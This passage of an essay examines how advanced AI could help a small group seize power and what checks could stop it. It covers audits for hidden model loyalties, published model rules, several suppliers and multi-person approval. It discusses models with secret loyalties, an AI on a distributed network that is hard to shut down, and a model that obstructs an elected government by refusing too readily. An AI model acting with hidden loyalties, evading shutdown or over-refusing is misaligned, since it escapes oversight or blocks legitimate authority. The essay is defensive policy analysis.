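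OpenAI's own check on its chief executive, Sam Altman, failed in November 2023. The non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss him, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board could not run the company without its staff. The employees' power protected the chief executive in this case, but it could restrain one in another dispute. Employees would lose this power if AI could do their jobs.

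### Is wide distribution safer?

OpenAI's founders initially hoped to prevent a dictatorship by spreading AI widely. In March 2016, Brockman proposed telling a *Wired* fact checker that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers.

An unnamed correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger, which prompted Sutskever's email about not sharing the science. In Sutskever's summary of the danger, an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware could use published research to build an unsafe system, which might then improve very fast. Bostrom later concluded that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI but could also intensify the race.

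Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, discussed shared control through blockchain organisations, whose members vote on what to fund and how to use it. They generally favoured the idea, and their own blockchain company paid for the work, so the dangers they admitted are more telling than the benefits they claimed. If members had to vote on a dangerous discovery, each of them would have to know about it and could leak it. With 100 voters and a 1% chance that each one leaks, the chance of at least one leak is

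1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

compared with about 5% for a group of five. Clifton and colleagues also warned that large groups may fail to agree, as countries have over climate change, and that one person could secretly hold many votes. An AI running on a widely distributed network would be hard to shut down.

Selling access to a closed model is a compromise between keeping it secret and publishing its weights. It helps prevent a few insiders from being the only ones who can use the model's abilities, but the company still decides who gets access.

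### Checks on a controlling group

The Forethought researchers propose that labs set and enforce rules against misuse, test models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest models with more than one group. They also want governments to limit how officials may use AI, supervise the labs, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Each measure addresses a different danger and has a weakness.

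| Check | Main danger it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Secret loyalties and hidden abilities | The lab withholds a model or important evidence |
| Published rules for models | AI that obeys one leader | Someone trains or runs a model without the rules |
| Access for several branches of government | One branch having far better AI | The executive controls what the others receive |
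| Several suppliers | One company's hidden loyalty reaching a whole army | The suppliers share a common flaw, or officials choose the most obedient |

Outside auditors would need to examine the training process as well as the finished model, because they can test only a small part of what a model might do. From a record of the model's data and instructions, they could learn who had tried to influence it. They would also have to check that the model in use was the one they tested. Labs already let METR and government institutes examine some internal evidence, but mostly to study the model's abilities and safety. An audit of how executives use AI would be more intrusive, and labs will probably resist it unless the law requires it.

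Published rules for AI models can partly replace the check provided by human soldiers who refuse orders. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. Claude is supposed to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks. Outsiders can read these rules and complain when a model breaks them, which they could not do if the rules were secret.

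Training doesn't guarantee that a model follows its rules, and the people who wrote the rules can train another model without them. When Anthropic published its constitution, the document covered the company's general-access models but not every specialised one. To prevent a seizure of power, the rules need to apply to internal and military models most of all, and an auditor needs to confirm that they do. The rules also have to let a model distinguish a coup from ordinary politics, because a model that refused too readily could obstruct an elected government, which would transfer power to the model's developer.

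If the executive branch alone had advanced AI, legislators and judges might not understand what the executive was doing, let alone be able to challenge it. Legislatures and courts could have their own secure access to equally capable models, with separate staff and a budget that the president could not cut off. Opposition parties might need access too, because a legislature controlled by the president's party may not want to investigate. Wider access would increase the risk of leaks and misuse, so not every legislator would get unrestricted hacking tools.

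Buying AI from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to corrupt a whole government, but it also lets officials look for the supplier with the fewest restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. If such limits exist only in contracts, a government can keep looking for a supplier willing to remove them, so a legislature would have to put the most important ones into law.

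A lab can also restrain its own leaders by requiring several people to approve sensitive uses of an internal model and by keeping records that no executive can delete. This is a stricter version of the shared approval that Gibbons's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. These measures would cost little and would make a secret plot harder, because more people would have to join it. The approvers would need to be independent of the chief executive and able to take their concerns to a regulator. California's protection for whistleblowers may not cover such reports, because it concerns single incidents that are deadly or very costly, and a gradual seizure of power might never cause one.
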